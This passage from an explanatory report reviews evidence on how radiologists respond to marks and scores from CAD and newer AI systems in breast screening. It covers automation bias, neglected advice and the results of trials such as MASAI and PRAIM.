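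Whether finding the extra DCIS was a benefit depends on how it would have developed. Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, told Ridley that most DCIS found by mammography will progress to invasive disease. Levman agreed and counted the shift in CAD's favour. Fenton replied that many of these tumours may grow so slowly that they would never be noticed in a woman's lifetime, or that a later mammogram would still catch them in time. Registry data cannot settle the question, because a registry counts every DCIS diagnosis as a cancer found, whether or not the woman would ever have become ill.

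## How do machine marks change what a radiologist sees and decides?

The most optimistic estimate of CAD's benefit is a 20% gain in sensitivity, which would mean finding five or six cancers per 1,000 women instead of four or five. Lehman and colleagues calculated that CAD would put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those 1,000 women's examinations. The radiologist would have to dismiss nearly all of them and act on the one mark that showed an otherwise missed cancer. A radiologist who reads 3,000 examinations a year would see 6,000 to 12,000 false marks and find three more cancers.

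CAD also marks most of the cancers that radiologists find unaided, but those marks don't increase the number of cancers detected. Any benefit therefore depends on how radiologists respond to a few useful marks, thousands of false ones, and unmarked areas. In experiments, radiologists have missed cancers the software had not marked, recalled healthy women because of false marks, and dismissed correct marks along with false ones. The registry studies of routine practice measured only the combined effect of these responses.

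### Cancers without a mark

In a British trial run by Taylor and colleagues, 50 readers interpreted 180 mammograms twice, once with CAD and once without. CAD made no significant difference to their average sensitivity or specificity. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied how often readers miss a cancer that the software has also missed. The trial included too few such cases, so they assembled a new test of 60 mammograms, half of them with cancer. In the 30 cancer cases, the software had marked the cancer in ten, only other places in eleven, and nothing in nine. Twenty readers from the trial took the new test with CAD. They recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% for all 50 readers using CAD in the trial.

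To check whether the new cancers were harder to see, Alberdi's team gave the same mammograms, without marks, to 19 other readers, who recalled 68% of the women with cancer. The table shows the share of correct decisions in each group.

| Mammograms | Readers with CAD | Readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in other places (11) | 53% | 66% |
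| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

The largest gap, 25 percentage points, is for cancers on mammograms with no marks. Six senior readers looked at these cancers again, knowing where they were, and judged some of them close to invisible. When Alberdi's group left out the six cancers that were probably undetectable, the figures for unmarked cancers rose to 33% with CAD and 54% without, which still left a gap of 21 points.

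Alberdi's group could not assign readers to the two conditions at random, because it planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. This seriously weakens the comparison. The readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including those whose cancer the software had correctly marked. Their overall rates give a criterion c of about 0.6, against 0.3 for the readers without CAD, and a d′ of 1.3 against 1.5. The readers with CAD may just have been more reluctant to recall women, even without the software. But general reluctance does not easily explain why the gap between the groups was nearly three times as large for unmarked cancers as for correctly marked ones.

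Stephen Taplin and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by having the same 19 radiologists read every mammogram with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart. They used 341 mammograms, two-thirds of them from women who developed breast cancer within two years. Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reports that sensitivity for cancers diagnosed within a year was 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it. For cancers the software marked, sensitivity was 82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it. For unmarked cancers, it fell from 37.4% without CAD to 30.1% with it. Specificity rose from 72% to 75% with CAD, according to HealthDay (2006).

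Taplin's figures also show that the software tended to miss the same cancers as the radiologists, so it helped least with the ones they were likely to overlook. Without CAD, the radiologists found more than four-fifths of the cancers the software could mark, but little more than a third of those it could not.

A radiologist might miss an unmarked cancer by never looking at it, or by looking at it and taking the lack of a mark as reassurance. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tested the first explanation by tracking the eyes of 47 people, none of them radiologists, as they searched artificial images for a target. For some of them, simulated software marked three-quarters of the targets. AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* reports that people who were shown marks spent much more time on the marked areas and searched less of the rest of the image. Drew said that the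 marks helped people with marked targets about as much as they hurt them with unmarked ones, even though the simulated software was meant to be comparable to a good commercial product.

There is also evidence that people are reassured when the software leaves an area unmarked. The psychologists Melina Kunar and Derrick Watson, who ran similar experiments with mammograms, report in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) that when the software's mark was in the wrong place, people were more likely to find a cancer and then call it benign. They had seen this in some, but not all, of their earlier experiments. In the British trial, Alberdi's group found that when readers had been unsure about a healthy woman's mammogram without CAD, they tended to move closer to the correct decision with it, possibly because the lack of marks settled their doubts.

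Treating a missing mark as evidence against cancer can be reasonable. In the trial, a third of all mammograms came from women with cancer, but at most a quarter of the unmarked ones did (one or two cancers and between 6 and 11 healthy women in each of the three sets). In the test by Alberdi and colleagues, a third of the unmarked mammograms came from women with cancer (9 of 27). The readers had learned from the trial that an unmarked mammogram was usually harmless, and nobody told them that this had become less true.

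### False marks that readers accept

The clearest sign that false marks lead to false alarms is that recalls of healthy women rose when 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms with CAD. The software placed an average of 2.8 marks on each case. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports that all 19 radiologists recalled more women with CAD. The increase ranged from 5% to 94%, so the same marks affected them very differently.

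*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (2008) examined how readers using CAD had handled 315 cancers and 861 normal mammograms, and found that they were more likely to recall healthy women whose mammograms had marks. This does not establish that the marks caused the recalls, because the software marks things that look suspicious, and readers might have recalled those women anyway. Only comparing the same mammograms with and without marks can separate the two explanations.

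By contrast, Taplin's radiologists and Alberdi's readers recalled fewer healthy women when they used CAD. The difference may be partly due to how many mammograms the software left unmarked. It marked 82% of the healthy women's mammograms in the study where recalls rose, but only 40% in Alberdi's test, so Alberdi's readers had many more chances to be reassured by an unmarked mammogram. No experiment has varied only the share of mammograms marked. If this explanation is right, the same product could raise or lower the recall rate depending on where its makers set the threshold for a mark.

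### Correct marks that readers dismiss

Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, tested CAD in the situation it was designed for. Eight radiologists read 300 mammograms, first unaided and then with CAD. Sixty-six of the mammograms contained a cancer that had been missed in ordinary screening, and the other 234 came from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two years. When the software correctly marked a cancer that the radiologists had missed, they ignored the mark 71% of the time.

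Sensitivity still rose by 9.9%, but the recall rate rose by 12.1%. An overall accuracy score, which resembles the area under the ROC curve but also requires the reader to point to the right place, rose from 0.641 to 0.659, a difference that could have been due to chance. If the radiologists had acted on every correct mark instead of 29% of them, the gain in sensitivity would have been roughly three times as large. To do that without recalling many more healthy women, they would have needed a way to tell which marks were correct.

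The radiologists seem to have used agreement between the two views of each breast as one cue. Diagnostic Imaging, reporting an early presentation of Nishikawa's results, says they were twice as likely to reject a correct mark when the cancer was visible in both views but the software had marked it in only one. This cue failed for the subtle cancers in the study because the software often recognised them from only one angle, although it is natural to expect a real tumour to be marked in both views.

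Nishikawa's group chose cancers that someone had already failed to see, and the 71% figure covers only those that the test reader missed as well, so it doesn't show how often radiologists dismiss correct marks in general. AuntMinnie describes a study of 201 cancers of all kinds, of which a single reader using CAD recalled 160 and ignored 16 that the software had correctly marked. Readers ignored correct marks on 5% of masses and 10% of calcium specks, but on four of seven areas of distorted tissue and 12 of 31 subtle lesions. They missed 41 cancers in all, and about 25 of those had no correct mark to ignore, so better software could have helped this group of women more than more attentive radiologists could.

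Radiologists who dismiss a correct mark are usually following a sensible policy, because nearly all marks are false, as they were in Freer and Ulissey's clinic. People accept far more alarms from a system that is right more often. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, on more than 100,000 scans. When the software flagged a clot, the radiologists agreed 84% of the time.

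A radiologist can dismiss nearly every mark and still rely on the software by taking an absence of marks as a sign that a mammogram is normal. If most mammograms have marks, one without any is unusual and gives the radiologist more information than another mark does. Alberdi's group suggested that this is why CAD seemed to have more effect when it marked nothing, even though its makers designed it to draw attention to cancers.

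### Strong and weak readers

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the British trial of 50 readers because they suspected that the lack of an average effect concealed gains for some readers and losses for others. They used the readings made without CAD to measure the difficulty of each of the 60 cancers and the skill of each reader. Difficulty was the share of readers who missed the cancer. Skill was sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for someone who recalls women at random and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes. They then used regression to estimate how the chance of recalling a cancer, with and without CAD, varied with difficulty and skill.

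With CAD, the 44 weaker readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers was 1.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or roughly 32 more correct decisions out of nearly 2,000. The six strongest readers' sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers was 14.5 points lower with CAD (3.4 to 25.7), or roughly 13 fewer correct decisions out of about 90.

The likely cause is again the overlap between human and machine errors. The software had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. Without CAD, the strongest readers recalled 40% of the harder cancers and the weaker readers 29%, so the strongest had more correct recalls to lose if they took the absence of a mark as a sign that no cancer was present. With CAD, the strongest readers' rate fell to about 26%, slightly below the weaker readers' unaided rate.

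This finding needs replication before anyone bases policy on it. Taylor's group had looked for a difference between more and less able readers in the same data and found none. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs between strong and weak readers, and between easy and hard cancers, after seeing where the effects were, and they call their analysis exploratory. They also identified the six strongest readers from the unaided session alone. People selected for a high score on one test usually do less well on the next, which may explain part of the 14.5 points. Povyakalo's group replied that readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity, but with a p-value of 0.08 and only 50 readers, this only partly answers the concern.

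Their more general point, which does not depend on the six readers, is that the effect of CAD on sensitivity equals the probability that it turns a miss into a hit minus the probability that it turns a hit into a miss. An average effect of zero could mean that readers ignore the marks, or that the marks change many decisions and do as much harm as good. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study of digital mammograms that found no effect and concluded that radiologists, overall, were not influenced by CAD, but an average cannot show that. In the British trial, where the average effect was also zero, readers changed their decision on about 28% of cases between the two readings, though many of those changes would have happened without the software.

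### Wrong advice and neglected advice

Newer systems often rate the whole examination as well as marking places on it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw fake BI-RADS suggestions from a supposed AI product, and breaks down the results by experience. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

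| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference. The least experienced radiologists could match the most experienced by following the machine, so their results on those cases are weak evidence of their own skill. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow suggestions that were too high, which in a clinic would lead to unnecessary tests.

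The fall of 37 to 60 points overstates how many errors the suggestions caused. Every reading in the experiment was assisted, so we don't know how the same radiologists would have graded the 12 mammograms alone. BI-RADS categories are also finer than a decision to recall, so moving from one category to the next counts as an error even if the woman would have been treated the same way. But the three groups differed too much to ignore, and experience clearly gave some protection. This does not contradict the losses among Povyakalo's strongest readers, because Povyakalo's group measured accuracy rather than years of practice, and compared the readers with their own unaided results.

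A large experiment on chest X-rays found the opposite fault: radiologists gave the machine too little weight, which economists call automation neglect. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists an AI system's estimated probability of disease for some cases and not for others. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people use AI advice, reports that the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. It found automation neglect both in Agarwal's data and in its own experiment.

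A short calculation shows what this means. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. The machine then gives a result that is six times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by six, giving 6 to 4, or 60%. The usual model of neglect raises the machine's factor to a power w, the weight that the person gives it:

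new odds = own odds × (machine's likelihood ratio)^w

With w = 1, the radiologist uses the evidence in full. With w = 0.5, the factor shrinks from 6 to about 2.4, and the radiologist reaches an estimate of 38%. If the threshold for treatment is 50%, correct advice has changed the estimate but not the decision.

Radiologists should give the machine's evidence full weight only if it is independent of their own. Both assessments are based on the same image, so the 20% already includes some of what the machine detects, and counting it again would also be a mistake. Agarwal's group found that radiologists did not allow for this overlap either. The group concluded that, unless radiologists could learn to correct these errors, it would usually be better to give each case to either the radiologist or the machine than to have one assist the other.

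Radiologists' neglect of machine advice on average is compatible with the harm that Dratsch's group found, because someone who gains too little from good advice can still be misled by bad advice. If the machine in the example were wrong, a radiologist who gave it half its proper weight would still move the wrong way, from 20% to 38%. The experiments also gave advice in different forms. A radiologist can adopt a suggested BI-RADS category without further thought, but must combine a probability with what they have seen.

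### What planted errors can show about routine work

Alberdi's and Dratsch's groups included many machine errors in their tests because they are too rare to study in routine screening. With four or five cancers per 1,000 women and software that misses a fifth of those cancers, a radiologist encounters about one unmarked cancer in every 1,000 examinations.

A test with planted errors can measure how often people go wrong when the machine has gone wrong. If the same people, or others chosen at random, also judge the same images unaided, the difference is the harm done by the machine's error. It cannot show how much harm occurs in practice, because that depends on how often the machine errs there:

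change in sensitivity = (share of cancers marked × change for marked cancers) + (share unmarked × change for unmarked cancers)

In Taplin's study, CAD raised sensitivity by 0.4 percentage points for marked cancers and lowered it by 7.3 points for unmarked ones. If the software marks 80% of cancers, the net effect is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 7.3, a loss of about 1.1 points. None of the registry studies could have detected a loss that small. The largest, by Lehman's group, found sensitivity two points lower with CAD, a difference that could have been due to chance. A serious effect in the laboratory is therefore consistent with almost no visible change in the clinic.

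The 7.3-point figure might also be larger or smaller at work. Thirty per cent of the later suggestions in Dratsch's experiment were wrong, and radiologists who noticed would have trusted them less than they would trust a product that seldom fails, which would make the test an underestimate. On the other hand, Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and Alberdi's readers had formed their opinion of CAD on a set where it did much better, which may have raised their trust. The most damaging errors were apparently also hard to notice. Only ten of Alberdi's 20 readers returned a questionnaire about the test, but four of those thought CAD had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five said its marks had been more useful, when it had missed about twice the share.

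The pulmonary embolism study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues shows how trust changes over a longer period. Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Some continued to reject about half, while others accepted nearly all. When the software found no clot, the radiologists agreed 97% of the time.

Growing agreement could mean that the radiologists had learned when the software was right, that the software had improved, or that they had stopped checking it carefully. Distinguishing between these explanations would take more than agreement rates. It would require independent diagnoses for the scans on which the radiologists and the software disagreed, and for a sample of those on which they agreed. Patient mortality did not change, which makes a large harm unlikely, but a modest number of missed clots might not have shown up in that measure.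 Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, which gave them a practical reason to dispute the software's results less often.

### Remedies

The oldest remedy is to show the marks only after the radiologist has searched without them. The Food and Drug Administration made this a rule for CAD from the start, and Alberdi's readers had similar instructions. Such an instruction is easy to ignore when the marks are already on a sheet of paper beside the film, but software can enforce it by hiding the marks until the first search is done. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), which deals with chest X-rays, explains that marks shown from the start may change the order in which a radiologist searches, while marks shown afterwards leave the usual systematic search intact.

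In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), Kunar tested when to show the marks, using volunteers rather than radiologists. People who searched the mammogram unaided before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. However, they missed more of the cancers that were correctly marked, 11% compared with 6%.

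The loss from delaying the marks matters more as software improves. If a system correctly marks 80% of cancers, and the delay lowers detection of those cancers by five percentage points, that alone lowers overall detection by four points. The delay would then be worthwhile only if it raised detection of the remaining cancers by more than 20 points. For a system that marks 90%, it would have to raise it by more than 45. Kunar's volunteers may be a poor guide to the size of either effect in radiologists, who search more thoroughly to begin with. But the calculation suggests that a delay suited to the CAD of 2004 could be a mistake with a much better detector.

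Hupse and colleagues (2012), at Radboud University Nijmegen Medical Center in the Netherlands, built a variant that showed its mark and a suspicion score only when the radiologist clicked on a place in the image. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* reports that radiologists detected malignant masses more accurately with this system than with ordinary marks. This design removes the distraction of false marks in places that the radiologist did not find suspicious. But it doesn't help with cancers that the radiologist has not noticed, which was the original purpose of CAD. People also have to choose to use it, and when Kunar gave volunteers the option of calling up marks, they did so in only about a third of trials.

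Warnings can help if they are strong enough. In the first of three experiments by Kunar and Watson, telling people about the benefits or costs of CAD made no difference to how much they relied on it. In the second, a more forceful warning about its errors, with matching instructions, reduced the number of cancers they missed because of wrong marks. The third found the same result with rarer cancers. Kunar's *The message matters* (2024) tested systems that give a yes-or-no message about the whole mammogram. People missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and appeared only to warn of a possible cancer, but they still relied on the system too much. Nobody has shown that such effects last through months of routine reading, once the warning has become familiar.

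*How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022) tested the effect of telling practising radiologists the machine's error rate. They took the false alarm rate into account when the system called a mammogram positive, but not when it called one negative. This is a small mistake, because the false alarm rate has little effect on the meaning of a negative result. With four cancers per 1,000 women and a hit rate of 90%, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% cuts the chance that a positive result is correct from 6.7% to 1.8%, but raises the chance of cancer after a negative result only from about 4 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. To judge a negative result, a radiologist needs to know how many cancers the system misses and of what kind. CAD mostly missed the difficult ones, so an average hit rate would have overstated its value on those mammograms.

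According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch has suggested showing users the probability behind each output, teaching them how the system produces its outputs, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. Showing a probability might discourage people from copying the system's category, but it doesn't teach them how much weight to give the probability. On average, the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment did no better with probabilities than without them.

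## Why have recent AI systems done better in breast screening?

In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists working with AI found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it. They needed 44% fewer readings and raised almost no extra false alarms. CAD never achieved this in a large study. The newer systems use deep learning to learn what cancer looks like from labelled mammograms, whereas programmers had to specify the features that CAD looked for. That may have made the newer systems better detectors, but screening programmes have also used and tested them differently from CAD.

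### How the Swedish trial used AI

The trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), enrolled nearly every woman who came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. After 172 opted out, a computer randomly assigned the other 105,934 to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure and the first results. Sixteen radiologists in Malmö read for both groups. Each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read for, so they could not reserve the AI for examinations where they expected it to help.

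In the AI group, an examination went through these steps:

1. Transpara, a commercial AI system, gave it a risk score from 1 to 10. The scale was meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. The hospital's image system put scores of 1 to 9 on a worklist for one reader and scores of 10 on a worklist for two. It also flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk.
3. The radiologist saw the score but first read the images without any marks.
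4. At the end of the reading, the radiologist turned on the marks. Only examinations with scores of 8 to 10 had them.
5. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her, or referred the case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. The instructions were to recall women in the extra-high-risk group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The scores divided the examinations very unevenly. The table shows what readers found in the AI group among the trial's first 80,000 women.

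| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Lång's group wanted the scores to influence the readers. A radiologist who opens the high-risk worklist knows that cancer is fairly common there (one examination in 14), which should counteract the prevalence effect. The group expected radiologists who knew which list they were reading to miss fewer cancers on the high-risk list and raise fewer false alarms on the low-risk one.

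### What the trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, which added data on the cancers diagnosed in the two years after screening.

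| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

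The differences in cancers found and in sensitivity were statistically significant. Specificity was the same in both groups, so the gain in sensitivity did not come from recalling women more readily, as it often had with CAD. The sensitivity and specificity give a d′ of about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without it.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The rate in the AI-supported group was 0.88 times that in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, or from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Before the trial, Lång's group had decided to accept AI-supported screening if it caused at most 20% more. The upper limit of 18% meets that standard, which is called non-inferiority, but the trial did not establish a reduction. The announcement carried by ecancer therefore overstated the result when it said that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by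 12%" in the following years.

Readers found 76 more cancers with AI, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start, so most of the additional ones probably would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, and some might never have made the woman ill. Hernström and colleagues give reasons to think many of them mattered: 53 of the 76 were invasive, most of the increase was in small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the lowest grade of DCIS did not increase. The next screening rounds will provide a better test, because if AI brought diagnoses forward, readers should later find fewer cancers in those women, and fewer advanced ones.

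The 44% reduction in workload is a reduction in the number of readings, because nobody measured how long they took. Lång's group estimated that AI had saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work over the first 80,000 women, assuming a rate of 50 examinations an hour. The saving may be smaller if the remaining readings take longer than average.

### Studies in Germany, Korea and Stockholm

The German study, PRAIM, was larger than MASAI but had no random assignment. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two of the 119 radiologists still read each examination, and each could choose between their ordinary software and a viewer with an AI system made by Vara, whose staff included some of the study's authors. An examination counted as AI-supported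 if at least one reader chose the AI viewer.

The system tagged 57% of examinations as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had what Vara calls a safety net. If a radiologist using the viewer judged one of these examinations normal, an alert marked the suspicious area and the radiologist had to reconsider.

Radiologists could choose which software to use, and this distorted the comparison. They could see in the worklist which examinations the AI had tagged as normal. Some read those in the AI viewer and then switched to their ordinary software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. The control group therefore received a disproportionate share of suspicious examinations. To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues took account of who had read each examination and whether the AI had tagged it, and gave most weight to examinations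 that had a similar chance of ending up in either group.

After the correction, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rates were 44.5 and 38.4. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends entirely on the correction. A placebo comparison, in which AI should have made no difference, showed a difference of only 0.8%, so the correction is probably sound, but PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI. More than half of the extra cancers were DCIS, the kind that CAD had been good at finding, and the 8% increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance.

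AI-STREAM, a South Korean study, tested AI in screening where one radiologist reads each mammogram. It compared radiologists' readings with and without software made by Lunit, for 24,543 women who attended the national screening programme in 2021 and 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Lunit highlights Insight MMG clinical results*. Medical Economics, drawing on an announcement by Lunit, reports that specialist breast radiologists found 13.8% more cancers with AI and general radiologists 26.4% more, with no increase in recalls.

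ScreenTrustCAD, led by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, tested AI as an independent reader. Two radiologists read each of 55,581 examinations without seeing the AI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that an examination went to a consensus discussion if the AI's score was above a set threshold, even when both radiologists had cleared it. The radiologists in that discussion could see the AI's findings.

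Dembrower's group could then compare different teams on the same women. One radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologist and AI also recalled 4% fewer women. Among the women recalled after the discussion, those the AI had flagged more often had cancer than those the radiologists had flagged (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*).

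### What explains the difference from CAD?

Researchers tested CAD and AI with some of the same study designs, so the two can be compared roughly like for like. The table includes Denmark's screening programme. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports the programme's results before and after it adopted AI.

| Comparison | CAD | Recent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers → one reader and the machine, same examinations | Gilbert's trial: 199 → 198 cancers, more recalls | ScreenTrustCAD: 250 → 261 cancers, fewer recalls |
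| Before → after adoption | Fenton's seven facilities: 4.15 → 4.20 cancers per 1,000, more recalls | Denmark: 7.0 → 8.2 cancers per 1,000, fewer recalls |
| One reader without → with the machine | Freer and Ulissey: 19.5% more cancers, more recalls | AI-STREAM: 13.8% more cancers for breast radiologists, no more recalls |

Better study design does not seem to explain AI's better results. MASAI assigned women at random, which protected it better than any of the CAD studies against differences between groups, but random assignment does not favour either group. AI also did well in the weaker kinds of study in which CAD did badly. The last row of the table is still a reason for caution, because Freer and Ulissey's gain with CAD was larger than AI-STREAM's with AI, yet the registry studies of CAD never showed such a gain in routine practice.

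Comparing AI with two readers rather than one cannot explain the extra cancers either, because two readers are harder to beat. But programmes with double reading tend to recall few women, which may matter. Readers in MASAI's control group recalled 1.9% of women, compared with about 9% in the CAD study by Lehman's group. The Swedish readers may therefore have been passing over more cancers that were visible and that a machine could point out. Lång and colleagues cite reviews in which 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

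There is good evidence that the detectors have improved. CAD often marked healthy women's mammograms, 82% of them in one test. In retrospective studies of the version of Transpara used in MASAI, the tenth of examinations with the highest scores included 87–90% of screen-detected cancers and 45% of interval cancers. Google's system, working alone on 115,973 British mammograms, had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2% (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). Sensitivity was low for both because the follow-up lasted 39 months.

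When there are fewer false marks, each mark also deserves more of the reader's attention. In PRAIM, radiologists saw fewer than nine safety-net alerts per 1,000 women, compared with thousands of false marks from CAD. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists changed their assessment after 48% of the alerts, whereas those in Nishikawa's experiment acted on only 29% of CAD's correct marks. Part of this improvement comes from Vara's design, which showed alerts only for very high scores and only after a radiologist had cleared the examination. CAD with such a strict threshold would also have produced few marks, but it would have missed many more cancers.

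Some AI systems are less accurate. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled 14 studies of AI reading alone and found an average area under the ROC curve of 0.89. In a new setting, they would expect a value between 0.73 and 0.96. Accuracy was not clearly higher in more recently published studies.

MASAI saved labour because it used AI to divide the work, and 92% of examinations had a score that sent them to only one reader. The effect of this division on the number of cancers found is harder to determine. Fewer second readings should lower detection slightly, but knowing which examinations are high-risk might raise it.

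Two studies without this division of work suggest that marks and alerts can account for most of the extra cancers detected. In a Spanish study cited by Hernström and colleagues, two readers used AI on every examination, and detection on ordinary mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000, much as it did in MASAI for women of the same age. However, the study compared these women with others screened earlier, and recalls rose too. In PRAIM, where every examination also had two readers, safety-net alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women, compared with a total corrected gain of 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues say that readers would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second reader might have caught some.

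ScreenTrustCAD comes closest to testing the detector without letting it influence the first readings, and the gain was only 4%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI did better because its radiologists had the scores and marks while reading, or because it used different software. MASAI cannot separate these explanations, because it introduced a new detector, new worklists and visible scores together. Separating them would take a trial with a third group, in which radiologists used the same AI but two of them read every examination.

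### Did readers rely too much on the AI?

MASAI's radiologists often overruled the software. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group, although they had been told to recall them unless the finding was obviously false. The false positive rate did not change, which Lång's group took as a sign that automation bias had done no harm. But that rate can only reveal bias towards accepting the software's alarms. A radiologist who trusts a low score too much will miss cancers, and those appear later as interval cancers.

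The interval cancer rate was no higher with AI, which makes a large harm of this kind unlikely. Gains among other examinations could still hide a smaller harm among the low-scored ones. Readers found six cancers in the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, but we can't tell from this how many they overlooked. In the retrospective studies of Transpara, more than half of interval cancers had scores below 10, and in MASAI such examinations had only one reader. Many of those cancers would have been invisible to any reader. Readers also found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI (31) than without it (40). These cancers can be subtle on a mammogram, and Hernström and colleagues consider whether the AI tends to give them low scores. However, the difference could be due to chance, and an earlier study did not support the idea.

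PRAIM allows a more direct check of whether the "normal" tag made readers less careful, because the AI also scored the control group's examinations. Among examinations tagged as normal, readers found 20 cancers in 154,891 in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). The lower rate in the AI group is what one would expect if the tag made readers less careful. However, readers sent tagged examinations to a consensus conference equally often in both groups (about 5%), and with so few cancers the difference could be due to chance. Radiologists who noticed something suspicious may also have switched to their ordinary software, which would have moved cancers into the control group. Even if the tag caused the whole difference, it led readers to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after safety-net alerts.

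Readers in PRAIM spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Eisemann's group calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, the gain in detection would have been 16.7% instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a similar calculation from Norway, in which sending only high-risk examinations to a radiologist would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Neither calculation shows how radiologists would behave if they saw only the suspicious examinations.

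Trust may also change with time. In MASAI, the gain in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues think the increase may reflect growing experience with the AI and trust in it, but it might also be due to chance. Lång and colleagues warn that readers may come to rely on AI too much if studies show it to be safe. MASAI ended in 2022, so it cannot show whether this is happening in the Swedish regions that have since begun to use the method routinely.

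### Settings where the evidence is thin

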